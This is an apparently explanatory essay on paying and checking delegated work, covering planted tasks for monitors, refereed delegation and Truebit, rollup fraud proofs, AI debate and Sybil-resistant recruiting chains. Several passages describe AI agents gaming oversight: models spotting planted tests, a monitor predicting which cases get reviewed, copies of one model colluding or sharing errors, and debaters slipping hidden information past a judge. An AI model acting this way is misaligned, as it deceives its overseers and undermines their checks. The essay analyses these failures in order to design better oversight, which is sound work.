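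As in Rahman's scheme, the bonus grows as the event becomes rarer. If she duplicates one assignment in a hundred, the bonus is $400c$. Ichihashi and colleagues acknowledge that limited funds, risk aversion and leaks could all spoil the scheme, and that people often can't share a task without noticing. Noticing is less of a problem with AI agents, because software can give two of them the same task and neither will know unless told. But rare, very large rewards are awkward in training, because most attempts give the model no feedback on whether it worked.

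Ichihashi and colleagues assume that agents don't collude. If the agents could make side payments, the principal would also have to outbid any bribe to an evaluator, as with the supervisors in Tirole's model.

### Whether a planted task can pass for a real one

Rahman's monitor must not be able to recognize planted cases without checking, but language models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best.

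Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models a simulated audit next to a real conversation and asked which looked more real. If the two were indistinguishable, the models would pick the audit half the time. They picked it between 1% and 14% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then had the simulator draft several versions of each step, had a copy of the tested model criticize them, and kept the most convincing one. This raised the range to between 6% and 26%, but the revised audits were also more likely to stray from what they were supposed to test.

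In the example with the worker and the monitor, the principal must pay more if the monitor can recognize planted cases. Suppose a glance that takes no effort lets the monitor flag 80% of planted cases while wrongly flagging 20% of real ones, which is roughly what a score near the top of Li and colleagues' range would allow. The monitor then earns 1.6 on average by reporting whatever the glance suggests, compared with 1 after deducting the cost of a proper check. The principal has to multiply his payments by 2.5 to make checking worthwhile again, and no payment would be enough if the glance were always right.

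These studies are probably too pessimistic about Rahman's scheme. They compare invented or standardized tests with real use, whereas Rahman's principal plants an omission in a real job. The customer, files and tools are real, and only a hidden instruction to the worker differs. A model told to skip some tests may still skip different ones from a model that cuts corners by itself. To reduce this risk, the principal could copy omissions from recorded cases of real shirking.

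She should also let ordinary software choose the cases. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told models to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. In one run with 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol picked 17 of the 18 whose identifiers, read as numbers, fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range, and none of the other 990. A monitor that could see the identifiers and knew this rule could predict almost exactly which cases would be reviewed, and check only those. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models they tested followed it almost perfectly.

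### When shirking agents give the same answer

Paying agents for agreement relies on the assumption that a shirking agent's report is unrelated to the facts. Ichihashi and colleagues' results for circular review also assume that two shirkers guess independently, but guesses by copies of one model are often correlated. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the goal was to match, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When the goal was to differ, copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

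Shared inputs make the problem worse because they can lead agents to make the same choice. Ezaki and colleagues gave groups of four GPT-6 Sol agents a yes-or-no choice without any communication. When all four saw the same identifier, 91% of the groups were unanimous, compared with 19% expected by chance. When each agent saw its own random identifier, the results were close to those expected from independent choices.

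If two shirking agents agree 90% of the time, they earn $1.8c$ and $3.6c$ on average under circular review. If both worked, they would earn only $1.25c$ and $2c$ after costs, so both prefer the equilibrium in which everyone shirks. The chain avoids this problem because its first agent has to match the principal, who isn't guessing.

The chain fails if an agent can guess the facts with little effort. A language model may know from experience which kinds of component tend to be faulty. With $e^{\lambda d}=2$, an agent who works matches its neighbour 75% of the time. If a guess matched 65% of the time instead of 50%, the average payment would have to rise from $3c$ to $7.5c$. If a guess matched 75% of the time, no bonus for matching could make the agent work.

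An agent could also examine the wrong component. The second agent in the chain earns its bonus for matching the first agent's report, so it would do better to inspect the first agent's component than its own. It would then match every time instead of three times in four, with the same effort if the two components are equally hard to check. Ichihashi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents can work only on their own tasks, for example because each has its own equipment. Sub-agents often have access to the same files, so an operator would have to restrict each one to its own part of the code or log which files it opens.

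## Rival agents and a referee that checks one step

Paying agents to agree fails if they can agree without doing the work. A principal can instead reward them for catching each other's wrong answers. She gives the same task to two rivals and checks nothing unless their answers differ. If they do, the rivals identify the exact step where their work diverges, and she checks only that step.

### Halving a disagreement

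*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) developed this method for a customer with a weak computer who rents several powerful servers. All the servers run the same program on the same input, and the customer acts as referee. The general scheme is called refereed delegation.

Suppose the program takes $2^{30}$ steps, a little over a billion, and two servers report different results. The referee asks both for the state of the computation (everything in memory) at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. She then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. After 30 rounds, she is left with a single step where the servers agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. She performs that step herself to see which server is wrong.

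A full state can be huge, so each server sends only a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other state shares. For the last step, it also sends the few pieces of memory that the step uses, with a proof that they match the hash. Sending more hashes per round shortens the dispute, and with 32 per round, six rounds are enough.

Some tasks allow an even shorter dispute. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) gives the example of multiplying two matrices. The challenger names one wrong entry and lists the running totals that lead to its value. The other side has to point to a total that doesn't follow from the one before. If the matrices have a thousand rows and columns, the referee does one multiplication, while each side does a billion.

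The customer gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, and she doesn't need to know which. If both servers give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and she accepts it. If they give different wrong answers, she may eliminate one and accept the other.

The method also shows only that a server ran the program correctly. If two agents disagree about how many of the four hundred login tests passed, a referee can settle it, provided the tests always run the same way, but the ruling doesn't show whether those tests would catch a real security flaw.

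### Why anyone would check

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed Truebit, which applies this method to Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Each computer repeats every calculation, so the network can handle only small ones. In Truebit, a solver does a large calculation elsewhere and posts the answer with a deposit. Anyone can act as a verifier and challenge the answer, and the network referees the dispute.

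An honest player can count on winning such a dispute. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) includes a computer-checked proof of this for its own dispute games. Getting an honest player to take part is harder. Canetti and colleagues assumed there would be one, but Teutsch and Reitwießner find this unrealistic in a large public system, where few people will check strangers' calculations without pay.

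Verifiers who check for money face the same problem as the auditor in the inspection game. If nobody cheats, checking earns nothing, so they stop. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. *opML* (2024), a design for running AI models under this kind of dispute system, derives the mixed equilibrium. If a check costs 1 and a validator is 1,000 better off catching a cheat than missing it, the submitter cheats one time in a thousand. If the submitter cheats even slightly less often, validators never check.

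### Truebit's deliberate errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner considered paying verifiers for each check, which gives them no reason to check carefully, and paying them for each error they find, which works only if they expect errors. Truebit therefore pays for finding errors and introduces some deliberately, similar to Rahman's planted shirking. About once in a thousand tasks, the rules require the solver to submit a wrong answer, and any verifier who reports it wins a jackpot.

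Nobody can be allowed to know in advance which tasks will require the solver to present a wrong answer. The solver first posts hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong. A random number from the next block of the ledger, combined with a secret number the solver committed to earlier, then determines which answer the solver has to present. Verifiers learn the secret number only after the deadline for challenges.

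A solver could undermine this by publishing its secret early. Verifiers would then see that a task carried no jackpot and ignore it, letting a false answer through. Zack Lawrence pointed out this attack after the first version of the design appeared. When someone reports a leak, Truebit discards the solver's answers, destroys half its deposit and gives the other half to the person who reported it.

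The jackpot also has to discourage verifiers from claiming it under several names. If $k$ parties report the same deliberate error, each receives $J/2^{k-1}$, where $J$ is the full jackpot. A verifier with one rival earns $J/2$. If it adds a second identity, it receives two payments of $J/4$, so it gains nothing. But the rule makes a verifier's income depend heavily on how many others turn up:

| Parties that report the error | Each receives | Jackpot needed to break even, as a multiple of the cost of one check |
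|---|---|---|
| 1 | $J$ | 1,000 |
| 2 | $J/2$ | 2,000 |
| 3 | $J/4$ | 4,000 |
| 6 | $J/32$ | 32,000 |

Customers pay for the jackpots through a tax on each task. Teutsch and Reitwießner put this tax at 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation itself.

### Does the jackpot work?

*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) showed that the protection against false identities holds for a single round but can fail when the game repeats. Suppose a check costs 1 and each of $m$ identities receives $4.5/2^m$. Two separate verifiers would receive 1.125 each and make a small profit. A third would reduce each payment to 0.56, less than the cost of a check, so nobody else joins.

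Now suppose one verifier always appears under two names. It collects 2.25 for a single check. Anyone else who joined would be the third identity and lose money. The verifier would earn the same 2.25 under one name, but a rival would then see only one verifier and enter in later rounds. So it keeps both names, and the customer sees two verifiers where there is only one. Kalodner and colleagues prove that every reward rule of this kind has an equilibrium with a single participant. That participant may still be honest, but the system was supposed to work without relying on any one party.

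Their own system, Arbitrum, lets whoever creates a contract name its managers, who can include people with a stake in the result, instead of trying to attract strangers. If all the managers sign a result, the network accepts it without checking. Otherwise, any manager can challenge it, and the two sides repeatedly halve the disputed computation until they disagree about a single instruction. This again assumes that at least one manager is honest, but the people who depend on the result now choose the managers.

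*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (Koch and Reitwießner, 2018), co-written by one of Truebit's designers, also proposes dropping the jackpots, because verifiers can hardly tell whether they will make money by taking part. Instead, the mechanism picks two or more solvers at random and pays each a steady fee. To discourage copying, every solver must mix a private number into its record of the computation. A solver who wants a partner to do its work must give the partner this number, which the partner can then use to claim half the solver's deposit. Koch and Reitwießner conjecture, but do not prove, that there is no cheaper way to copy.

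If an attacker controls a sixth of the solvers, it gets both places on a two-solver task at most 2.8% of the time, and all three places on a three-solver task less than 0.5% of the time. In the original design, with an average of five honest verifiers per task who choose tasks at random, a false answer goes undetected less than 1% of the time. By these figures, the two designs are about equally secure. The newer one repeats all the work at least once, while the older one depends on a lottery to attract verifiers.

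Truebit's later history doesn't settle which is better. It lost about $26.6 million in January 2026, The Block reported in *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). The thief exploited an arithmetic error in the contract that sold Truebit's token, according to CPO Magazine's *$26 Million Stolen in Truebit Crypto Hack*, so the theft isn't evidence for or against the jackpots.

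### Who gets the cheat's deposit

The largest use of these disputes today is in optimistic rollups, services that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results there. A proposer posts each result with a deposit. The result stands unless a validator challenges it with a fraud proof within a set period, usually about a week.

Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, proposes testing validators directly instead of planting errors. A posted result is a single hash that summarizes all the accounts and is computed from two other hashes. The system occasionally asks a randomly chosen validator for those two hashes. A validator that has processed the transactions already knows them, while one that hasn't misses the deadline and pays a penalty. Lee finds an equilibrium in which proposers are honest and all validators are attentive, with penalties under $1,000 and tests in fewer than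 1% of periods.

With ten validators and a test in 1% of periods, each validator is tested in 0.1% of periods. A penalty of 1,000 dollars then costs an inattentive validator 1 dollar per period on average, so it deters inattention if staying attentive costs less than that. Unlike a deliberate error, the test does not spoil any work. However, the answer is short and easy to pass on, and the proposer and every attentive validator know it, so a lazy validator could buy it.

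A second paper, *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025), shows that a cheating proposer may lose very little even when it is caught. Suppose the winner of a dispute receives a share $\alpha$ of the proposer's deposit. As soon as an honest validator objects, the proposer can file its own objection through a validator account it secretly controls, and lose to that account first. It then loses only $(1-\alpha)$ of the deposit. According to Lee, most rollups give the winner nearly the whole deposit, so the loss is close to zero.

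Even without such an account, the proposer can auction off the right to win the dispute. Suppose the reward is 100,000 dollars, and nine validators value it at amounts spread evenly between 99,000 and 100,000 dollars. If the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the proposer gets back about 99,800 dollars and the winner gains about 100. Lee concludes that validators will bid if the winner's gain exceeds the cost of bidding. But each validator has only a one-in-nine chance of winning, so its expected gain is about 11 dollars, and bidding would have to cost less than that. This makes the auction harder to carry out than Lee suggests.

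The false result is still rejected in both cases, but validators have less reason to watch for the next one because the honest validator earned little or nothing for checking. Destroying most of the deposit would hurt the cheat but wouldn't help the validator. Lee reports that Arbitrum guarantees the winner only 1% of what the loser forfeits. With a deposit of 100,000 dollars, that guarantees only 1,000 dollars to a cheat who challenges itself, and the same to an honest challenger. Lee proposes delaying the reward and having validators submit sealed objections, so that the proposer cannot see an objection and submit its own first.

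Operators are now applying the same approach to language models. In *EigenAI* (2026), a firm that runs a model posts a deposit, and anyone can dispute an output. A randomly chosen committee then reruns the model and compares the results byte by byte. This could expose a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but only if the model gives exactly the same output every time, so the system has to enforce this. The system also needs a majority of about two-thirds of the committee, whereas refereed delegation needs only one honest server.

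The paper argues that cheating loses money at any reasonable probability of a challenge. The verifier's dilemma is about that very probability, though, and it falls when cheating is rare. EigenAI also runs occasional random audits, which help, but the forfeited deposit goes to challengers and committee members. A cheating operator that challenged itself could recover part of it. (A later section covers proposals to settle payments between agents through such disputes.)

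### Many liars at once

When anyone can join, an attacker can file thousands of false claims, and the honest party has to defeat them all. The original halving method handles this badly. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, an essay by a contributor to the rollup project Cartesi, explains that the method shows which party lied during a dispute, but not whether the answer that party posted was false. An attacker can post the correct answer and then lose the dispute on purpose, so honest players cannot safely rely on someone else who posted the same answer to defend it.

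*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) solves this by having each player commit in advance to every step of the computation. Nobody can then defend a correct claim with false intermediate states, so players with the same claim can form one team. The claims meet in a knockout tournament. Against 1,023 false claims, the honest team has to win ten matches. But *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* puts a match at about a week, so the result could take ten weeks.

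Arbitrum's newer design, BoLD, runs all disputes at the same time and finishes in a fixed period. The honest side must then match the attacker's spending, up to a point that depends on the size of the deposits. The essay estimates that a tenfold advantage for the honest side would require a deposit of $1 million, and a hundredfold advantage $1 billion. The essay comes from a competitor, but it also criticizes Cartesi's own design for its delays. In both designs the referee still checks very little, but the honest party bears the delay or the expense.

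### When there is no program to halve

Most work that people delegate to language models, such as judging whether some login code is safe, is not a fixed sequence of steps that a referee can search by repeated halving. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a substitute. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge declares the winner. Each can break its case into smaller claims, and the other picks one to attack, until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to decide.

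"AI Safety via Debate" compares debate to a board game. If each position allows 40 moves, there are about $10^{16}$ ways to play ten moves. Two expert players need to play out only one of them to show a spectator who is winning, because each has an incentive to choose the best move. In the same way, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

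The claim is that in equilibrium, when both debaters play perfectly, the honest one wins. The judge only has to follow one line of argument and decide whether its last claim is true. But the debaters may need practically unlimited computing power, so we can't use the result to predict what happens with real ones.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, which keeps both the judge's work and the honest debater's work manageable. They assume that a person could in principle answer the question by following a written procedure, and that some of its steps call for human judgement. Human judgement varies, so each of these steps has some probability of producing a "yes".

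Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) set out the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Debater A claims that the procedure would answer "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. At each step of the procedure, A states the probability of a "yes", and the two debaters jointly produce a random number, which neither can control, to decide the step's outcome. Debater B can stop the debate at any step to challenge A's probability. The judge then samples the judgement at that one step many times. B wins if A's figure was off by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise A wins.

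If the procedure would say "yes" that often, A has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent. The debaters need computing time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The judge consults human judgement far less often than someone carrying out the whole procedure would.

The number of samples is still enormous, and it depends on $K$, which measures how much the final answer shifts when the judgements shift slightly. If $K$ is 1, the tolerance is 1/600, and the protocol's formula gives a minimum of 19 million samples of the disputed judgement. A tighter proof might reduce this number, but so far the theorem shows only what is possible in principle, not how to run a debate with human judges.

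### Arguments that nobody can take apart

Doubly-efficient debate works because both sides follow the same procedure, so an honest debater can recognize a false step. If a debater may choose how to break up the question, it can choose a way in which nobody can find the false step. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano discussed in 2020.

A quick test can show that a 300-digit number isn't prime, and so must have factors, even when nobody can find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number has no factors. Without knowing where any factor is, it divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but it can't tell which without factoring the number, so it has to guess at each of about 500 successive splits.

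*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes what the second debater has to do. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator states how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then has to challenge one of these estimates.

Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and exactly one is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being true. To beat it, the prover would have to show that some estimate is wrong, which requires knowing more about the steps than the estimator does. The conclusion depends on all hundred steps being true, so the estimates don't support it, and the judge rejects it.

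A true argument with a hundred necessary steps looks almost the same as one with a hidden flaw, because the judge cannot measure the difference between 99% and 100% on each step. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences, and the principal cannot accept a true claim that has no stable argument. An honest prover with a stable argument can always win. An honest estimator with about as much computing power as a dishonest prover can win on average, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. The judge must still be able to decide the smallest claims.

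The principal may also need more than a correct verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win in several ways, and may choose one that also serves some other aim. A debater asked whether the login code is safe could win with true statements chosen to make the developer distrust a rival's software. In their model, a debater shifts its probabilities slightly, within the tolerance, to pass on information about an unrelated matter. Each shift is too small to lose the debate, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds. This limits the strategy but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't stop a debater from choosing which true statements to make.

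### Rivals that are wrong together

All these schemes need at least one rival that is right and willing to object. Suppose each of two agents gets 10% of its tasks wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of tasks, so a perfect referee could get 99% right. But suppose they are copies of one model, and when one is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 80% of the time. Then both are wrong on 8% of tasks, and the referee gets at most 92% right, only slightly better than the 90% she would get with one agent.

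Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one set of benchmarks. Using models from different companies doesn't always help. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so they may work less well as rivals.

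In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A vote fails when most of the models share a mistake. A perfect referee could find the right answer as long as one model gave it, which would raise accuracy from 84.3% to roughly 98.4%. Real debates would achieve only part of that gain, because a model that picks the right option may not be able to defend it, and a legal question doesn't reduce to a step that anyone can check.

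The gain is smaller with fewer rivals. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 difficult science questions, and all four were wrong on six of them. The sample is small, but in a debate among the four on those six questions, no model would have argued for the right answer without being told to.

A principal can order one copy of a model to attack whatever another copy says. This helps catch mistakes the model would notice on a second look, but not a false belief that both copies hold. The rivals might also fail because they collude. Koch and Reitwießner argue that a conspiracy among solvers will break down, because each member can earn more by secretly challenging the shared answer. That is less certain for copies of one model, which might all betray the conspiracy or all keep to it.

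Shared errors don't cause disputes, so the referee can't detect them. With the two copies above, 100 tasks lead to about 4 disputes and 96 agreed answers, of which 8 are wrong. The principal has to review a random sample of the agreed answers herself, as she does with answers that an auditor doesn't flag.

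## A recruiting chain and the problem of false identities

Truebit had to guard its jackpots against verifiers who appear under several names. The same problem arises when a principal doesn't know who can do a job and pays people to pass her request on until it reaches someone who can. She sees the names on the chain that led to the answer but can't tell whether each belongs to a different person. A 2009 contest tested such a chain with real money.

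### Ten red balloons

On 5 December 2009 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. About 4,000 teams entered, of which perhaps 50 to 100 were serious. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes. It had recruited almost 4,400 people in the preceding day and a half.

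Members of the team explain their method in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010). They set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder received $2,000, whoever had recruited the finder received $1,000, that person's recruiter received $500, and so on up the chain. With $r$ people in the chain, the payments in dollars add up to

$$4000\left(1-\frac{1}{2^r}\right),$$

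which stays below 4,000 however long the chain is. A chain of four people costs $3,750, and the remaining $250 went to charity, according to Popular Science's *MIT Harnesses Online Crowds to Beat Darpa Balloon Challenge* (2009).

The recruits formed 845 separate trees, the largest with 602 people and the deepest with 14 levels. Each person recruited about 0.8 others on average, so recruiting would have died out without people steadily joining the team directly. Each person who joined directly led to about four more recruits. In an earlier study of a newsletter whose readers could win a lottery by recommending it, each reader who recommended it brought in an average of 0.26 subscribers. The difference is weak evidence for the payment rule itself, because the tasks were very different and the MIT team had no comparison group that it recruited without payment.

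### Why anyone would recruit a rival

A recruit might find the balloon before his recruiter does, so recruiting has to be worth the extra competition. Pickard and colleagues examine two extreme cases. In one, recruits search places that nobody else would have searched. They don't compete with their recruiter, and they give him an extra chance of a payment, so he should recruit everyone he knows.

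At the other extreme, someone in the group is certain to find the balloon, and everyone is equally likely to be that person. Suppose three people know about the search, and two of them each have one friend they could recruit. Each of the two can expect to earn the following amount per balloon:

| | The other recruits nobody | The other recruits a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits nobody | $667 | $500 |
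| Recruits a friend | $750 | $600 |

Each of the two searchers earns more by recruiting, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither recruited than if both did. This prisoner's dilemma benefits the principal, who wants as many searchers as possible. In larger groups, everyone recruiting all their friends is an equilibrium as long as no single person controls access to more than half the group.

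The rule also gives the finder no reason to hide the person who recruited her, because she gets $2,000 no matter how many recruiters are above her in the chain.

### The invented recruit

A finder who invents a recruit and reports the balloon under that name collects $3,000 instead of $2,000, with $2,000 going to the false name and $1,000 to the finder as its recruiter. A second invented recruit brings the total to $3,500, and with enough of them the finder gets almost the whole $4,000. Some of this money would otherwise go to real recruiters. If Alice recruited Bob, and Bob reports through one invented recruit, Alice gets $500 instead of $1,000. Computer scientists call the use of false identities a Sybil attack.

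Pickard and colleagues found no successful attack in their data, perhaps because the contest ended before people noticed the opportunity. They suggest certified addresses, reputation ratings or prosecution as defences. To make inventing one recruit unprofitable, the team would have to catch a third of those who tried it, assuming it paid nothing to anyone it caught. If people could invent any number of recruits at the same risk, it would have to catch half.

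### Letting each person make the next offer

False identities are useless if everyone on the chain negotiates their own payment. Jon Kleinberg and Prabhakar Raghavan modelled such a system in 2005 and called it a query incentive network. The principal offers a reward for an answer. Anyone who receives the offer and doesn't know the answer can offer part of the reward to his own contacts and keep the difference. Passing an answer back costs each person 1. Someone who makes an offer to his own false identity only pays himself. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) proves that using a single identity is an equilibrium here, at least under one method of choosing among several answers.

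The principal pays for this through the margins that people keep, as she did with intermediaries. Take a single line of people, each with the same tiny chance of knowing the answer. Someone who receives an offer of $r$ could offer the next person 1, which reaches one more person, or 2, which reaches two and so doubles the chance of success. After his own cost of 1, he compares $(r-2)\times 1$ with $(r-3)\times 2$, so he offers 2 only if $r$ is at least 4. The same reasoning gives the reward needed for longer lines:

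| People the query reaches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the principal must offer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 90 | 416 |

Passing the answer back along the line of seven costs at most 7. The other 409 is there to persuade each person to give up enough of his margin.

Branching makes this cheaper because each further level adds more people. If everyone has $b$ contacts on average, the increase in reward needed for one more level is roughly the previous increase divided by $b-1$, plus 1. The increases settle at about 2 with three contacts, but more than double each time with 1.5. The reward therefore grows slowly with the rarity of the answer if $b$ is above 2, and very quickly if it is below. *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks* (Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues, 2007) shows that this threshold holds for any random pattern of contacts, but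 disappears if the principal wants to be almost certain of an answer, because she then has to pay a great deal whatever $b$ is.

In 2012, Manuel Cebrian of the MIT team and his colleagues studied a cheaper arrangement called split contracts, in which people agree on fractions of the reward instead of fixed sums. In equilibrium, the principal can get an answer with reasonable probability at low cost whenever $b$ is above 1. But Chen and colleagues point out that someone who knows the answer can sign a split contract with a false identity and keep the whole reward.

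### A small chain that resists false identities

A principal who sets all the payments herself can make false identities unprofitable. Let $x(j,n)$ be the payment to the $j$-th person in a chain of $n$. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, give an exact test for whether a rule of this kind resists false identities. Whatever the person's position and the length of the chain, it must be true that

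$$x(j,n+1)+x(j+1,n+1) \;\le\; x(j,n).$$

The left-hand side is what the person would collect under two names. Checking one extra name is enough, because each further name repeats the same step. The MIT rule fails the test, since 2,000 is less than 1,000 + 2,000.

Zhang and colleagues propose a rule that passes it:

$$x(j,n) = (1-\alpha)^{j-1}\,\alpha^{\,n-j}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the payment to a finder who reports directly and $\alpha$ is below ½. Suppose $\delta$ is $4,000 and $\alpha$ is 1/3. The principal can reach only Alice, who knows Bob, who knows Carol, who has seen the balloon.

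| | MIT rule, one name | MIT rule, one false name added | Resistant rule, one name | Resistant rule, one false name added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | $500 | $750 | $444 | $444 |
| Bob | $1,000 | $1,500 | $889 | $889 |
| Carol | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,778 | $1,778 |

Nobody now gains by adding one false name, and adding a second loses money and would leave Carol with $1,383. Alice and Bob earn nothing if they don't pass the request on, and Carol earns nothing if she doesn't report the balloon. Each of them therefore does best to cooperate under a single name, whatever the others do. The principal pays $3,111, compared with $3,500 under the MIT rule.

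The saving comes at the finder's expense. Her payment falls by a third with every extra link, so at the end of a chain of fourteen she would get about $21. Every resistant rule has this problem to some degree, because the inequality requires one extra link to reduce the finder's payment by at least as much as her direct recruiter receives.

Carol would therefore like to leave out Alice and Bob and report directly to the principal, which would earn her $4,000. Zhang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the principal can reach only her own contacts, but anyone could sign up on the MIT team's website. The principal could also gain by cheating. If she inserted an invented name above Alice, she would cut her payments to the three from $3,111 to $2,074, so they need to be able to check the chain too.

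The three could also pose as one person and collect $4,000 between them. Their gain of $889 equals Bob's payment. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a rule pays everyone on the chain and resists false identities, some groups of three or more can gain by posing as one person. The only rules that resist both kinds of manipulation pay only the first person and the finder, so Bob has no reason to pass the request on.

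Chen and colleagues' own rule gives most of the reward to the finder and her direct recruiter. A recruiter who uses several names can still place only one directly above the finder, and the extra names push him down to a level where that position pays less. If people have more than one contact on average, the expected cost grows only with the square of the number of levels. But the rule protects against false names only on average, so a recruiter who already knows where the answer is may still gain from using one.

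### When each name has to buy something

In multi-level marketing, false identities cost money because the seller rewards customers for the purchases they bring in, so every extra name has to buy the product. *Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing* (Emek, Karidi and colleagues, 2011) examines geometric rules, in which the reward for a purchase shrinks by a constant factor with each level. These are the only rules with all three of the following properties: rewards from separate branches add up, only the number of buyers at each level matters, and a buyer's reward can be calculated from her recruits' rewards.

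When buyers are rewarded for both direct and indirect recruits, the price of the product doesn't always deter them from using false names. Suppose the product costs $20, and a buyer gets $5 for each direct recruit, $2.50 for each of their recruits, and so on. A buyer with ten direct recruits earns $50. If she buys a second copy under a false name and recruits the ten through it, she earns $50 under the false name and $30 under her own. After paying for the second copy, she has $60, which is $10 more than she would have earned without it.

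Emek and colleagues offer two reward rules that resist false identities. The first is a geometric rule that ignores each buyer's largest branch, and it works only if she keeps all her real recruits under one name. The second works however she divides them among names, but it is hard to explain and leaves many recruits unrewarded. Both rules pay nothing in a plain chain, where each buyer has one recruit. Emek and colleagues also prove that no resistant rule can guarantee a recruiter a fixed fraction of what even her least rewarded recruit earns. They test whether a buyer gains by splitting into several identities, but they don't solve for how much people would recruit in equilibrium.

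### A limit on the length of the chain

Another way to discourage false names is to make them use up something valuable. *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues, 2011) applies this idea to Bitcoin, a digital currency in which computers compete to authorize each transaction and earn its fee. The owner of a computer that receives a transaction therefore has a reason not to forward it to the others.

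Their rule sets a maximum chain length $H$ and pays nothing for longer chains. If the fee is 1 and the winning computer is at position $h$, it receives $1+\beta(H-h+1)$, and every other name on the chain receives $\beta$. The winner gains nothing by adding false names, because it already receives as much as it would by extending the chain to the limit. A computer further up can earn an extra $\beta$ by adding a name before it passes the transaction on, but the transaction then spreads one level less far. If each computer has three others below it, the one that adds a name loses almost two-thirds of the descendants that might have earned it a reward.

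The total payment is always $1+H\beta$, or twice the fee if $\beta$ is $1/H$. That version works only if at least $2H+13$ computers know of the transaction from the start, because a computer with few outside rivals does better by not creating more. A combined version needs only 15 such computers and costs at most three times the fee on average. Honest behaviour, in which every computer passes the transaction on under one name, is the only behaviour that survives every order of repeatedly removing dominated strategies (those never better than some alternative and sometimes worse).

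This is a weaker guarantee than Zhang and colleagues give for Alice, Bob and Carol. Babaioff and colleagues prove that in their setting, with chains of three or more, no rule can make honesty each computer's best choice regardless of what the others do. The guarantees differ because a computer that passes on a transaction creates a rival for the fee, while Alice doesn't know where the balloon is and so loses nothing by telling Bob.

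### How much a recruiter can earn

A short calculation shows what the principal loses when she can't tell names apart. Suppose a finder receives $F$ if she reports alone. If she names a recruiter, she receives $F'$ and the recruiter receives $R$. Inventing a recruiter costs her $c$, so she won't do it if

$$F'+R-c \;\le\; F.$$

If she can also leave out a real recruiter, she will name him only if $F' \ge F$. Together these conditions require $R \le c$, so the principal can pay a recruiter no more than the cost of faking one. The rule in the example with Carol avoids this limit only because she can't leave Bob out. The MIT team paid $1,000 to the direct recruiter, so it needed people to find the effort, risk or guilt of inventing a recruit at least as bad as losing $1,000.

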